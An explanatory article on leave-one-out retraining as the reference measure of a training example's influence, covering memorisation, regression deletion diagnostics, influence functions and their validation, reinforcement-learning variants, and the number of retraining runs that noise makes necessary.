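# Leave-one-out retraining and downsampling estimators of training data influence

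## What is the influence of one training example?

The influence of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour when the model is retrained without it. Statisticians have studied this quantity for regression lines since the 1970s. Researchers now use it on neural networks to find mislabelled data, trace a prediction back to the examples behind it and study how much a network memorises. On a large dataset, removing each example in turn takes too many training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained a few thousand models on random subsets of the data, and used the results to test whether networks benefit from memorising rare examples.

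### Training and retraining

A model is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and predicts a label such as "bee". The training set is the collection of examples used to determine the parameters, each pairing an input with a label. A training program usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the given labels. Researchers check the finished model on test examples, which also pair inputs with labels but are kept out of training.

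No parameter in a trained network depends on only one picture, so we can't remove a picture's influence by deleting particular parameters. The direct way to find out what the network would have been like without the picture is to delete it from the training set and retrain fully from fresh parameters.

Chance complicates the comparison. The training program picks the starting parameters and the order of the examples at random, and a number called the random seed determines those choices. With a different seed, the same data produces a slightly different model, which may label some test pictures differently. Small variations in the hardware's arithmetic can have the same effect even with the same seed. All such differences between models trained on the same data are called training noise.

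### Leave-one-out influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define leave-one-out (LOO) influence as the loss on a test example after the removal minus the loss before it:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_D)$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $z_i$ is the example under study, $\theta_D$ are the parameters after training on $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus z_i}$ are the parameters after training on $D$ without $z_i$.

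Suppose a model's loss on a test photograph of a bee is 0.4, and retraining without one of the training photographs raises it to 0.9. That training photograph has an influence of +0.5, because the prediction was better with it in the data. If the loss had dropped to 0.3 instead, the influence would have been −0.1, and the photograph would have been slightly harmful. Hammoudeh and Lowd call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. The sign is a convention that differs between papers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) subtract in the other direction in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, so a helpful example has a negative value.

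With a single training run on each side, the difference in loss contains training noise as well as the effect of the example. Feldman and Zhang use a form of the definition that builds the noise in:

$$\text{infl}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = p_D(z_{\text{test}}) - p_{D \setminus z_i}(z_{\text{test}})$$

The first term, $p_D(z_{\text{test}})$, is the probability, over the randomness of training, that a model trained on the full training set labels the test example correctly. The second is the same probability for a model trained without $z_i$. One could estimate the influence by training 100 networks with $z_i$ and 100 without it. If 90 of the first group and 30 of the second labeled the test example correctly, the estimated influence would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

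The probability form subtracts in the opposite order from the loss version because high accuracy is good and high loss is bad, so in both versions a positive number means that the example helped. The probability form is easy to read because it always lies between −1 and 1, but it is coarser. If removing an example makes every network less confident about a test picture without changing any network's answer, the loss version reflects the change, but the probability form is zero.

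Averaging over seeds also makes the estimate describe a training procedure rather than one trained model. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this average as a separate quantity, expected influence, and note that an example's influence in individual runs can vary substantially around it. Wang and colleagues instead measure influence within a single run, because large language models often go through their training data only once, so a document's position in the sequence matters. Their measure, trajectory-specific LOO influence, deletes an example from the one training step at which it occurs and keeps the starting parameters and all other batches the same. Two identical documents can then receive different values if one comes early and the other late, whereas the average over random orders gives them the same value. The single-run measure is better suited to auditing a particular released model, and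 the average to studying how a kind of network responds to a kind of data.

### Memorisation as influence on oneself

Nothing in the definition requires the test example to come from outside the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a label as the case where the two examples are the same:

$$\text{mem}(z_i) = p_D(z_i) - p_{D \setminus z_i}(z_i)$$

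This quantity is also called self-influence. Feldman knew of no earlier formal definition of label memorisation, although people had used the word loosely for years.

Suppose a dataset contains an ordinary, well-lit photograph of a bee and hundreds of similar ones. Networks trained with that photograph label it correctly nearly every time, and so do networks trained without it, because the other bees are enough. Its memorisation is something like 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. If an annotator has labelled a similar photograph "mushroom" by mistake, the score is close to 1, because "correct" in the formula means matching the dataset's label, even when that label is wrong. Networks trained on the mistake usually reproduce it, since standard training fits nearly every example, while networks trained without it predict "bee". A correctly labelled but very strange photograph, such as one of a bee half hidden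 in a flower and seen from below, can score just as high, because nothing else in the data leads to the right answer.

The scores Feldman and Zhang estimated with their subset method follow this pattern. They looked at photographs of bobsleds from ImageNet, small pictures of bees from CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits from MNIST. Pictures with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

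A high self-influence score therefore does not separate a useful oddity from an annotation error, but an example's influence on other examples can. If networks trained without the half-hidden bee also fail on a similar bee in the test set, memorising its label was useful beyond that one picture. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) write in *SoK*, a review of definitions of memorisation, that rare examples tend to have high self-influence, but only some of them strongly influence any test example.

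The difference is also near zero when the networks fail to fit the example at all, since both probabilities are then close to zero, or when the training set contains an exact copy, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place. A mislabelled photograph that appears twice can therefore look unmemorised by this measure even though every network predicts the wrong label for it.

The score is continuous, so any threshold between memorised and not memorised is a choice. Feldman suggests a fixed constant such as 0.5. Feldman and Zhang took 0.25 as a significant level in their experiments.

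### From regression lines to neural networks

Statisticians deleted data points and refitted models long before deep learning. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed measuring how far deleting one point moves the estimated coefficients of a linear regression, which fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) by minimising the squared errors. This measure, now called Cook's distance, scales the movement by the statistical uncertainty of the coefficients.

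Cook tried it on a small dataset that relates six economic variables to total employment for the years 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 had the largest effect, moving the estimate to the edge of the 35% confidence region around the original estimate. A conventional search for outliers would have picked 1956, which had the largest error once the errors were put on a common scale, but removing 1956 changed the estimate less than removing 1951 or 1962.

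A point can be unusual without being influential. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of course notes on outliers, fits a line with a slope of 1.96 to a cloud of points. Adding a point with unremarkable coordinates that breaks the pattern lowers the slope to 1.69. Adding instead a point that is far outside the cloud but on the line changes the slope only to 2.00.

Taken literally, Cook's method requires one regression on all the data and another for each deleted point, $n + 1$ regressions for $n$ points. Linear algebra removes that burden. Write $\hat{m}_i$ for the prediction at point $i$ from the full data, $y_i$ for the observed value, and $H_{ii}$ for the leverage, the share of the prediction at point $i$ that comes from $y_i$ itself. The prediction at the same place after deleting the point is exactly

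$$\hat{m}_i^{(-i)} = \frac{\hat{m}_i - H_{ii}\, y_i}{1 - H_{ii}}$$

Rearranging shows that including the point shifts its own prediction by $H_{ii}\,(y_i - \hat{m}_i)/(1 - H_{ii})$, which can be computed without refitting. This shift is a direct precursor of memorisation, a measure of how much a point affects the prediction for itself. If a point is 2 units from the line fitted with it included, the shift is 2 units when its leverage $H_{ii}$ is 0.5 and only about 0.22 when its leverage is 0.1.

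Cook and Weisberg collected such methods in their 1982 book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the LOO approach to the "case deletion diagnostics" there. Neural networks have no comparable exact formula. Their parameters result from many small updates, and computing one example's exact effect can be intractable in the worst case. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that uses gradients and curvature to predict, without retraining, the effect of removing an example. Feldman's 2019 definition kept the older idea of actually deleting the example and added probabilities to account for randomness in training.

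### Cross-validation and word-for-word copying

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains the same models, each with one example removed, but uses them to estimate how well the method will do on new data. It tests each model on its missing example and averages the errors, so it doesn't need a model trained on the full data. Influence is measured separately for each example, by comparing the model trained without that example to the model trained on the full data.

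In the memorisation formula, the second term is the accuracy that cross-validation would give for example $z_i$. Averaged over the training set, the first term is the training accuracy and the second is the cross-validated accuracy, so average memorisation is the difference between them. For randomly drawn datasets, Feldman states that the expected average memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap, the amount by which accuracy on the training data exceeds accuracy on new data. Gaps of more than 20 percentage points are common, and they imply an average memorisation above 0.2.

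An average score of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the examples scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every example scoring 0.2. For this reason, Usynin and colleagues object to older work that equated memorisation with overfitting and measured it by the generalisation gap, which cannot show which examples were memorised.

In discussions of language models and image generators, "memorisation" often means that the model outputs a piece of its training data almost word for word or pixel for pixel. One can establish this by comparing a single model's output with its training data, whereas memorisation in Feldman's sense requires a comparison with models trained without the example. An example can be memorised in one sense but not the other. A famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages may be easy to extract from a language model, yet deleting one of those pages would change almost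 nothing. An image classifier outputs only labels, so it cannot reproduce a training image, but it can completely memorise that image's label.

### Subpopulations and singletons

Two more terms describe which examples are likely to score high. A subpopulation is a group of similar examples within a class, such as pictures of one species seen from one angle within the class "bird". Feldman says that subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. A singleton is the only example of its subpopulation in the training set. When the rest of the data is a poor guide to a singleton's label, a model that gets the label right has memorised it.

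In many datasets, the rare subpopulations form a long tail. Each is tiny, but together they make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman argues that to come close to the best achievable accuracy on such data, a model must memorise singletons, which are the only training examples from their subpopulations. This includes singletons that turn out not to improve accuracy, because a single example is not enough to determine whether others like it will appear later.

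## Why is retraining without the example the reference for influence?

The influence of a training example is the effect of removing it from the training data, and retraining on the remaining data measures that effect directly. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from the same counterfactual but approximates it with an influence function. Researchers usually treat leave-one-out (LOO) retraining as the reference and judge measures that need less compute by how well they predict its results.

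Retraining also doesn't depend on the assumptions used to derive influence functions, which are that the loss has first and second derivatives and that training has reached the loss's single lowest point. LOO retraining works the same way for a decision tree, a regression line or a network whose training stopped early. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Compared with retraining, influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples, because the second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to the corner. When they computed influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the predicted changes and the actual changes from retraining had a correlation of 0.95.

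LOO influence averaged over seeds is a causal effect in the same sense as the result of a randomised trial. The training runs are the patients, and the treatment is the presence of the example. Runs with and without the example use random seeds and an otherwise identical procedure, so the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. Some seed noise remains because the number of runs is limited. Feldman and Zhang's probability form is this effect when the outcome is whether the model labels the test example correctly. The effect is relative to the rest of the dataset, so an example with an exact duplicate has an influence of about zero.

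### A regression with three points

A small regression shows what an approximation can miss. Fit the line $y = \theta x$, which passes through the origin, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares gives the slope

$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643$$

Without the third point, the slope is 5/5 = 1.000, so that point raises it by 0.643.

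The exact deletion formula gives the same answer without refitting. The full-data line predicts 4.929 at $x = 3$, so the third point's residual is 1.071. Its leverage is 9/14, or 0.643, which equals the change in slope only by coincidence. Dividing the residual by 1 minus the leverage gives 1.071/0.357 = 3, the vertical distance between the third point and the line fitted without it. That line predicts 6 − 3 = 3 at $x = 3$, and its slope is 1.

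An influence function starts from a gentler change. Suppose the third point counts with a weight $w$, where $w = 1$ is the full dataset and $w = 0$ is deletion. The slope is then

$$\theta(w) = \frac{5 + 18w}{5 + 9w}$$

The influence function extrapolates linearly to $w = 0$ from $w = 1$, where the slope changes at a rate of 45/196, or 0.230. It therefore predicts that deletion lowers the slope by 0.230, about a third of the true 0.643. The actual rate increases as the weight falls and reaches 1.8 at $w = 0$. The third point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature that limit how far the slope moves, but the influence function uses all 14 even to predict the slope without that point.

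The same calculation for each point gives:

| Deleted point | Leverage | Slope after deletion | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | 1.692 | +0.049 | +0.046 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | 1.900 | +0.257 | +0.184 |
| (3, 6) | 0.643 | 1.000 | −0.643 | −0.230 |

In least squares, the predicted change always equals the true change multiplied by 1 minus the leverage, so it is 93% of the true change for (1, 1) but only 36% for (3, 6). The approximation is therefore worst for unusual points, which are of most interest in a study of memorisation, though it still puts the three points in the right order.

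For a model with many parameters, the influence function predicts that removing $z_i$ changes the loss on a test example by

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i; \theta)$$

The two gradients $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ give the rate at which each example's loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, and $n$ is the number of training examples. A training example has a large predicted influence if its gradient is large and lines up with the test example's gradient in directions where the average training loss has low curvature. Every quantity in the formula comes from one trained model.

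### Grading influence functions by retraining

Koh and Liang checked the formula against actual deletions. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with a single best solution, on 55,000 MNIST digits and picked a test digit that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training digits with the largest predicted influence, they retrained the model without that digit. The changes in loss on the test digit closely matched the predictions.

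Their second test used a convolutional network (a network designed for images) with only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, so further training would still have lowered the loss. Its Hessian was also unsuitable for the formula, so they added a small constant to the diagonal (damping). For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the pairs lie on a rising straight line. However, each retraining continued from the trained network for 30,000 steps without the example, instead of starting from fresh parameters. Later tests used the same shortcut, and it became a main point of dispute.

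Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with small networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They measured agreement between influence estimates and retraining results with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. With weight decay, the Pearson correlation for the MNIST test digit with the highest loss was 0.95 for the small convolutional network but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network.

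The pattern was not uniform. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, agreement for one network was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it. Agreement also depended on which examples were tested. For the small MNIST network, it was good on the training digits with the highest predicted influence, the kind of example behind Koh and Liang's 0.86, and much worse on digits at the 30th percentile.

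Basu and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet that casts doubt on the retraining. They trained a ResNet-50, then deleted 50 images one at a time, training for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each deletion. For both test images, the correlation with the predictions was below 0.15. They then trained the original network for two more epochs without deleting any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Extra training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

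Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to too little repetition. However, they retrained only the last layer, which may have limited the effect of depth. On larger networks the agreement also fell sharply, and they suspect the shortcut caused this. The test loss settled smoothly during retraining on Iris but jumped on MNIST, a sign that the network had left the solution it started from.

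They also object to the Spearman correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the predicted and actual changes were close in only one of them. The same problem appears in the three-point regression, whose predictions have a perfect rank correlation with the true effects but miss almost two thirds of the largest one.

Basu and colleagues checked the shortcut against retraining from scratch and found only small differences in the parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. The next study found larger differences between the two kinds of retraining.

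### When the two disagree

A low correlation shows that the formula and the retraining disagree, but either could be the source of the problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, moved from retraining to the formula in five steps and measured how much each step contributed to the disagreement:

1. **Warm start.** Retraining from fresh parameters and retraining from the trained network can end in different solutions, because many settings of a large network fit the data about equally well. The formula describes only the surroundings of the trained network.
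2. **Proximity.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
3. **Non-convergence.** If the original training stopped early, continuing it improves the fit to all the remaining examples, whichever example is missing.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from the full dataset to the deletion. This is the entire error in the three-point regression.
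5. **Solver.** The Hessian of a real network is too large to invert, so programs approximate the result.

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence terms "gaps" because they are differences between answers to different questions. They use "error" only for the linearisation and solver terms. They tested models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For each model, they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured how far the outputs on the training data moved at every step. All five terms were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, the three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement.

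They then defined the quantity that remains once the gaps are out of the way, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j\big(f(\theta, x_j),\, f(\theta^s, x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters, $f(\theta, x_j)$ is the model's output on training input $x_j$, and $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss. The first term keeps the outputs close to those of the trained model. The second favors a higher loss on the removed example $z_i$, and the third keeps the parameters near their trained values, with strength set by the damping constant $\lambda$. The trained model is already the best solution before the removal, so the result excludes the extra improvement from longer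 training.

In the three-point regression without damping, this minimum is at a slope of exactly 1.000, the same as for real deletion. A converged model with a single best solution has no gaps, so the PBRF and LOO retraining agree. In neural networks they can differ greatly. The table gives the Pearson correlations that Bae and colleagues found on MNIST between the change in test loss predicted by the influence function and three versions of the true change.

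| Network | Retraining from fresh parameters | Retraining from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that influence functions track the PBRF, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. The retraining columns are harder to interpret because, with only 20 deletions per network, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could be chance. Each deletion also had only one retraining rather than an average over many seeds, so training noise could have hidden a real relationship. The formula did not predict the outcome of a single retraining, but it could still predict the average well, which this experiment did not test.

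Bae and colleagues argue that when a network has not converged, influence functions may be more useful than retraining, because much of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. This is a fair criticism of tests that continue from the trained network without a control, such as the one on ImageNet. It applies much less to LOO influence as Feldman and Zhang define it, because the networks with and without the example are all trained from scratch for equally long.

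The PBRF describes how a trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions as they are. That is often enough for finding mislabelled data. Koh and Liang, for instance, flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked the emails by predicted self-influence. Checking them in that order found the flipped labels sooner than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss. But the PBRF is a poor guide to whether a network needs a rare example to recognise others like it, because it starts from a network that has already learned from the example and penalises changes to the network's other predictions. Retraining from scratch removes everything the network learned from the example, including features that it uses on other pictures.

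More recent work has mostly overcome the low correlations with retraining. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a more accurate solver and a better-averaged reference. For the reference, they trained networks from several seeds on each of 100 random subsets containing half of the training data. They calculated the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the retrained models. Influence functions scored around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 when the predictions were averaged over several trained networks. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the new solver with this averaging scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for an older approximation.

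Influence functions therefore predict retraining to a useful degree, and solver error can matter more than it did in the 2022 experiments. The reference required a lot of compute, including 1,000 fine-tuned models for GPT-2, a small language model. The scores are also for removing half the data at once, where the total effect is large compared with the noise. A method can rank such subsets fairly well and still be wrong about many individual examples.

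### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a published model may not have the code that trained it or the money to run it again. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose a different standard for this situation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (NeurIPS 2025). They propose training the model further with and without an example to measure how sensitive it is to that example now, because they argue that someone with only the finished model can't measure how much the example contributed to it.

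Let $\theta^f$ be the final parameters, and let $T(\theta^f, D)$ be the parameters after further training on a dataset $D$. With test loss as the outcome, the proposed standard is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(z_{\text{test}};\, T(\theta^f, D \setminus z_i)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(z_{\text{test}};\, T(\theta^f, D)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation averages over random seeds, which control the order of the examples. Subtracting the second loss removes the general benefit of more training, which the ImageNet test did not control for. If two more epochs lower the test loss by 0.6 with the example and by 0.5 without it, the example's score is 0.1.

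Wei and colleagues found that this subtraction left a bias on some datasets, so in their main experiments they instead compared each deletion with the average over all the deletions they tested. They removed 50 or 100 examples, one at a time, and used 100 seeds. They ran these experiments on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of sentences labelled by sentiment.

They used the results to evaluate eight approximations that need only gradients from the final model. The simplest, the product of the training and test gradients without a Hessian, was among the most accurate after a little further training, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never reached the same peak. Agreement with further training rose with more seeds in every case, and most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20. On the images and sentences, agreement was much lower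 for all the methods, so these approximations are not yet a reliable substitute for further training there.

Further training measures whether the example still affects the model as training continues. An example that shaped the model early on may now score near zero because the other data is enough to preserve what the model learned from it. The score also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave the right length open. The method still requires the original training data, which many model publishers withhold. Sensitivity may be the more relevant quantity for someone deciding how to fine-tune a downloaded model, but retraining from scratch remains the reference for claims about how the model came to be what it is.

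### When the learner collects its own data

LOO retraining on a fixed dataset assumes that deleting one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its own actions, as when a language model trains on rewards for its own answers, so an early experience affects which experiences it has later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for this case. In both, the learner observes an event but does not learn from it. It then either trains on the later data exactly as recorded or collects new data.

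The choice of reference can change whether an example's influence comes out positive or negative. Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines, A and the worse machine B. In the first round, B happens to pay out, which raises the learner's chance of choosing B from 0.5 to 0.8. If it plays B in the second round, it loses and never chooses B again. If it plays A, its chance of choosing B doesn't change.

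In a run where the learner played A in the second round, replaying that round without the lesson from the fluke leaves the final chance of choosing B at 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the fluke looks harmful. But if the learner can choose again in the second round, the fluke gives it an 80% chance of trying B and finding out that B is bad. Its final chance of choosing B is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without the lesson. The fluke was therefore helpful, because it made the learner more likely to test the bad machine.

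Rege proves that such reversals can occur in a two-round problem of this kind, even after averaging the replay over the possible second rounds. Rege also proves that, in general, replay results can't determine the effect when the learner collects new data, even with a replay for every possible continuation. The replayed effect and the effect with new data are close when the learner changes only slightly after each event and keeps a reasonable chance of making either choice. Replay measures how an event changed what the learner learned from the data it saw afterward. Letting the learner collect new data measures the event's total effect on the final learner, which is closer to the original meaning of influence.

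*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of LOO influence for online reinforcement learning that includes this effect on later data. This version removes one use of one experience from a training update and lets the rest of the training, including data collection, continue. In the paper's simulated lunar landing task, some experiences looked harmful after one round of training but proved beneficial over a longer run.

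Liu and colleagues also tested how much the later data matters, using two simulated walking robots and retraining with newly collected experience. Their estimator had an LDS of 0.192 on one robot when it included the effect on later data and 0.191 when it left that effect out. On the other robot, both versions scored 0.218. This suggests that replay may often be good enough, but the evidence is limited. The test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which gives a changed learner little time to gather different data, and correlations near 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. They also warn that the effect on later data need not be small in other settings.

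## How many retrainings does a reliable answer take?

If training were deterministic, leave-one-out (LOO) retraining would take $n + 1$ runs for $n$ examples, one on the full dataset and one for each deletion. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that would be 50,001 runs. Training noise makes the number far larger because each comparison needs many runs.

### Counting the runs

Take the probability form of influence, and let $p$ be the probability that a network trained without example $z_i$ labels a test example correctly. To estimate $p$, train $R$ such networks and count the fraction that are right. Each network is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/4. The standard deviation of the fraction is therefore

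$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

In the worst case, reaching a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes $R = 1/(4\sigma^2)$ runs per example. For $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 25 runs per example, or 1.25 million runs for 50,000 examples. The networks trained on the full dataset add little to the total because all the examples share them, and a thousand are enough to estimate the other probability to within about 0.016. The total is of the order of $n/\sigma^2$, which Feldman and Zhang estimate at millions of runs for a dataset of this size.

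A standard deviation of 0.1 is enough only for large effects. It easily separates an influence of 0.6 from zero, but most examples have far less influence than that. The ordinary bee photograph, for example, has an influence of 0.02 on itself. Networks trained without it still label it correctly 97% of the time, so the variance is small and three runs are enough for $\sigma = 0.1$. But measuring an influence of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes about 290 runs.

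Searching for influential examples also produces false positives. Suppose that networks label a certain test picture correctly half the time, and that no single training picture affects this. After 25 runs for each deletion, chance alone would give more than 300 of the 50,000 training pictures an apparent influence of 0.25 or more. Feldman and Zhang mention that Carlini and colleagues failed to find single MNIST training digits that affect single test digits. Such pairs do exist in MNIST, so Feldman and Zhang take the failure as confirmation that direct LOO retraining can't find them with a feasible amount of computation, even on a dataset this simple.

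### How noisy are single retrainings?

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether LOO scores stay the same when computed several times. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST digits, all 0s and 1s, and on about 800 handwritten As and Bs from CoMNIST. For each of 200 test characters, they measured the influence of every training example by comparing one run that included the example with one that left it out, both starting from the same initial parameters. They then repeated the procedure with different initial parameters, a different data order or a different batch size, and compared the resulting scores.

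| What changed | Rank correlation, MNIST | Shared top tenth, MNIST | Rank correlation, CoMNIST | Shared top tenth, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.037 | 19% | 0.004 | 12% |
| Data order | 0.046 | 17% | 0.005 | 10% |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 27% | 0.016 | 13% |

Two unrelated rankings would share 10% of their top tenth by chance. On CoMNIST, an example in the top tenth of one set of scores was therefore hardly more likely than any other to be in the top tenth of the next.

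This is partly because the tasks are easy. The networks labelled 95 to 100% of the characters correctly, and with hundreds of similar digits in the data, deleting any one of them changes very little, so the real differences between examples are tiny compared with the noise. If the noise in two sets of scores is independent, the Pearson correlation between the sets is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. On MNIST this correlation was 0.043 across initialisations, which implies that the noise had about 22 times the variance of the real differences. Averaging $R$ runs per deletion divides the noise variance by $R$, so two sets of averaged scores would reach a correlation of 0.9 after roughly 200 runs per deletion. Scoring 1,000 digits would therefore take about 200,000 runs.

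K and Søgaard conclude that LOO influence is a poor gold standard, and recommend averaging influence scores over many states of the model. Their results are good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence against LOO influence itself, because the scores in the table come from single runs and Feldman and Zhang's definition already includes the average. A measure can also be stable and still perform poorly. The cosine similarity between training and test gradients gave almost the same scores for every initialisation, with a Pearson correlation of 0.955 on MNIST, but it was among the worst methods at finding examples that K and Søgaard had planted to corrupt the model.

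Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, tested whether averaging recovers the signal. They trained a small network on UCI Concrete, a table of concrete mixes and their strengths, and deleted single examples. They predicted the new outputs with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of giving an example less weight through every step of training. The correlation between these predictions and the outputs of individual retrained networks was close to zero. When they averaged both the predicted and the actual outputs over seeds, the correlation rose with the number of seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of them. They concluded that the low correlation came from noise and not from a flaw in leave-one-out itself.

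This result comes from one small network and one test input, so it doesn't show how many seeds a larger model would need. But it makes it more likely that training noise hid a real relationship in the experiments of Bae and colleagues, who retrained once per deletion.

### Influence as a difference between distributions

Averaging over seeds keeps only part of the information in the retrained networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the idea that a dataset determines a whole distribution of possible models, from which each training run draws one. They define the influence of an example as

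$$\text{DistInf}(z_i) = \Delta(P, Q)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of some outcome over runs with the example, $Q$ is the distribution over runs without it, and $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between them. The difference in means gives the familiar averaged LOO influence. Other choices are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the outcomes in $P$ to turn them into $Q$.

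The choice of measure can change which example ranks as most influential. In a small regression task with one input variable, deleting one point changed the average prediction most. Deleting the point next to it changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained networks, and this second point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of the training data by the effect of removing them. The top tenth by mean and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their subsets on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. For mean and variance, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give.

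When influence is measured as a change in the probability of classifying a test example correctly, that probability describes the whole distribution of outcomes, because each trained network is either right or wrong. For the loss and other continuous outputs, the mean doesn't describe the spread, which is harder to estimate. If the output is roughly bell-shaped across runs, 25 runs give its variance with a standard error of about 29% of its value, which will usually hide the effect of deleting one example.

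*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence using the same comparison of distributions. An example's influence depends on how easily someone who sees only the outcome of a training run could tell whether the run included that example. If the outcomes with and without it look alike, deleting it has no effect distinguishable from the noise. Privacy researchers use the same test to measure how much a model leaks about its training data.

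Their motivating case shows why the mean can be a poor basis for choosing which example to delete. Deleting one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once is better off deleting the first, since deleting the second will probably make no difference. Deleting the second is better for someone who plans to train many models and keep the best one.

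A curve fully describes how well two distributions can be told apart by giving the lowest possible rate of missed deletions for each rate of false alarms. Panda and colleagues reduce this curve to one number. Training consists of many small, similar updates, and they prove that as the number of updates grows, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with the same spread. The influence $\mu$ is the distance between the means of these distributions, in standard deviations. With $\mu = 1$, the best possible guess from a single run is right 69% of the time. With $\mu = 0.1$, it is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

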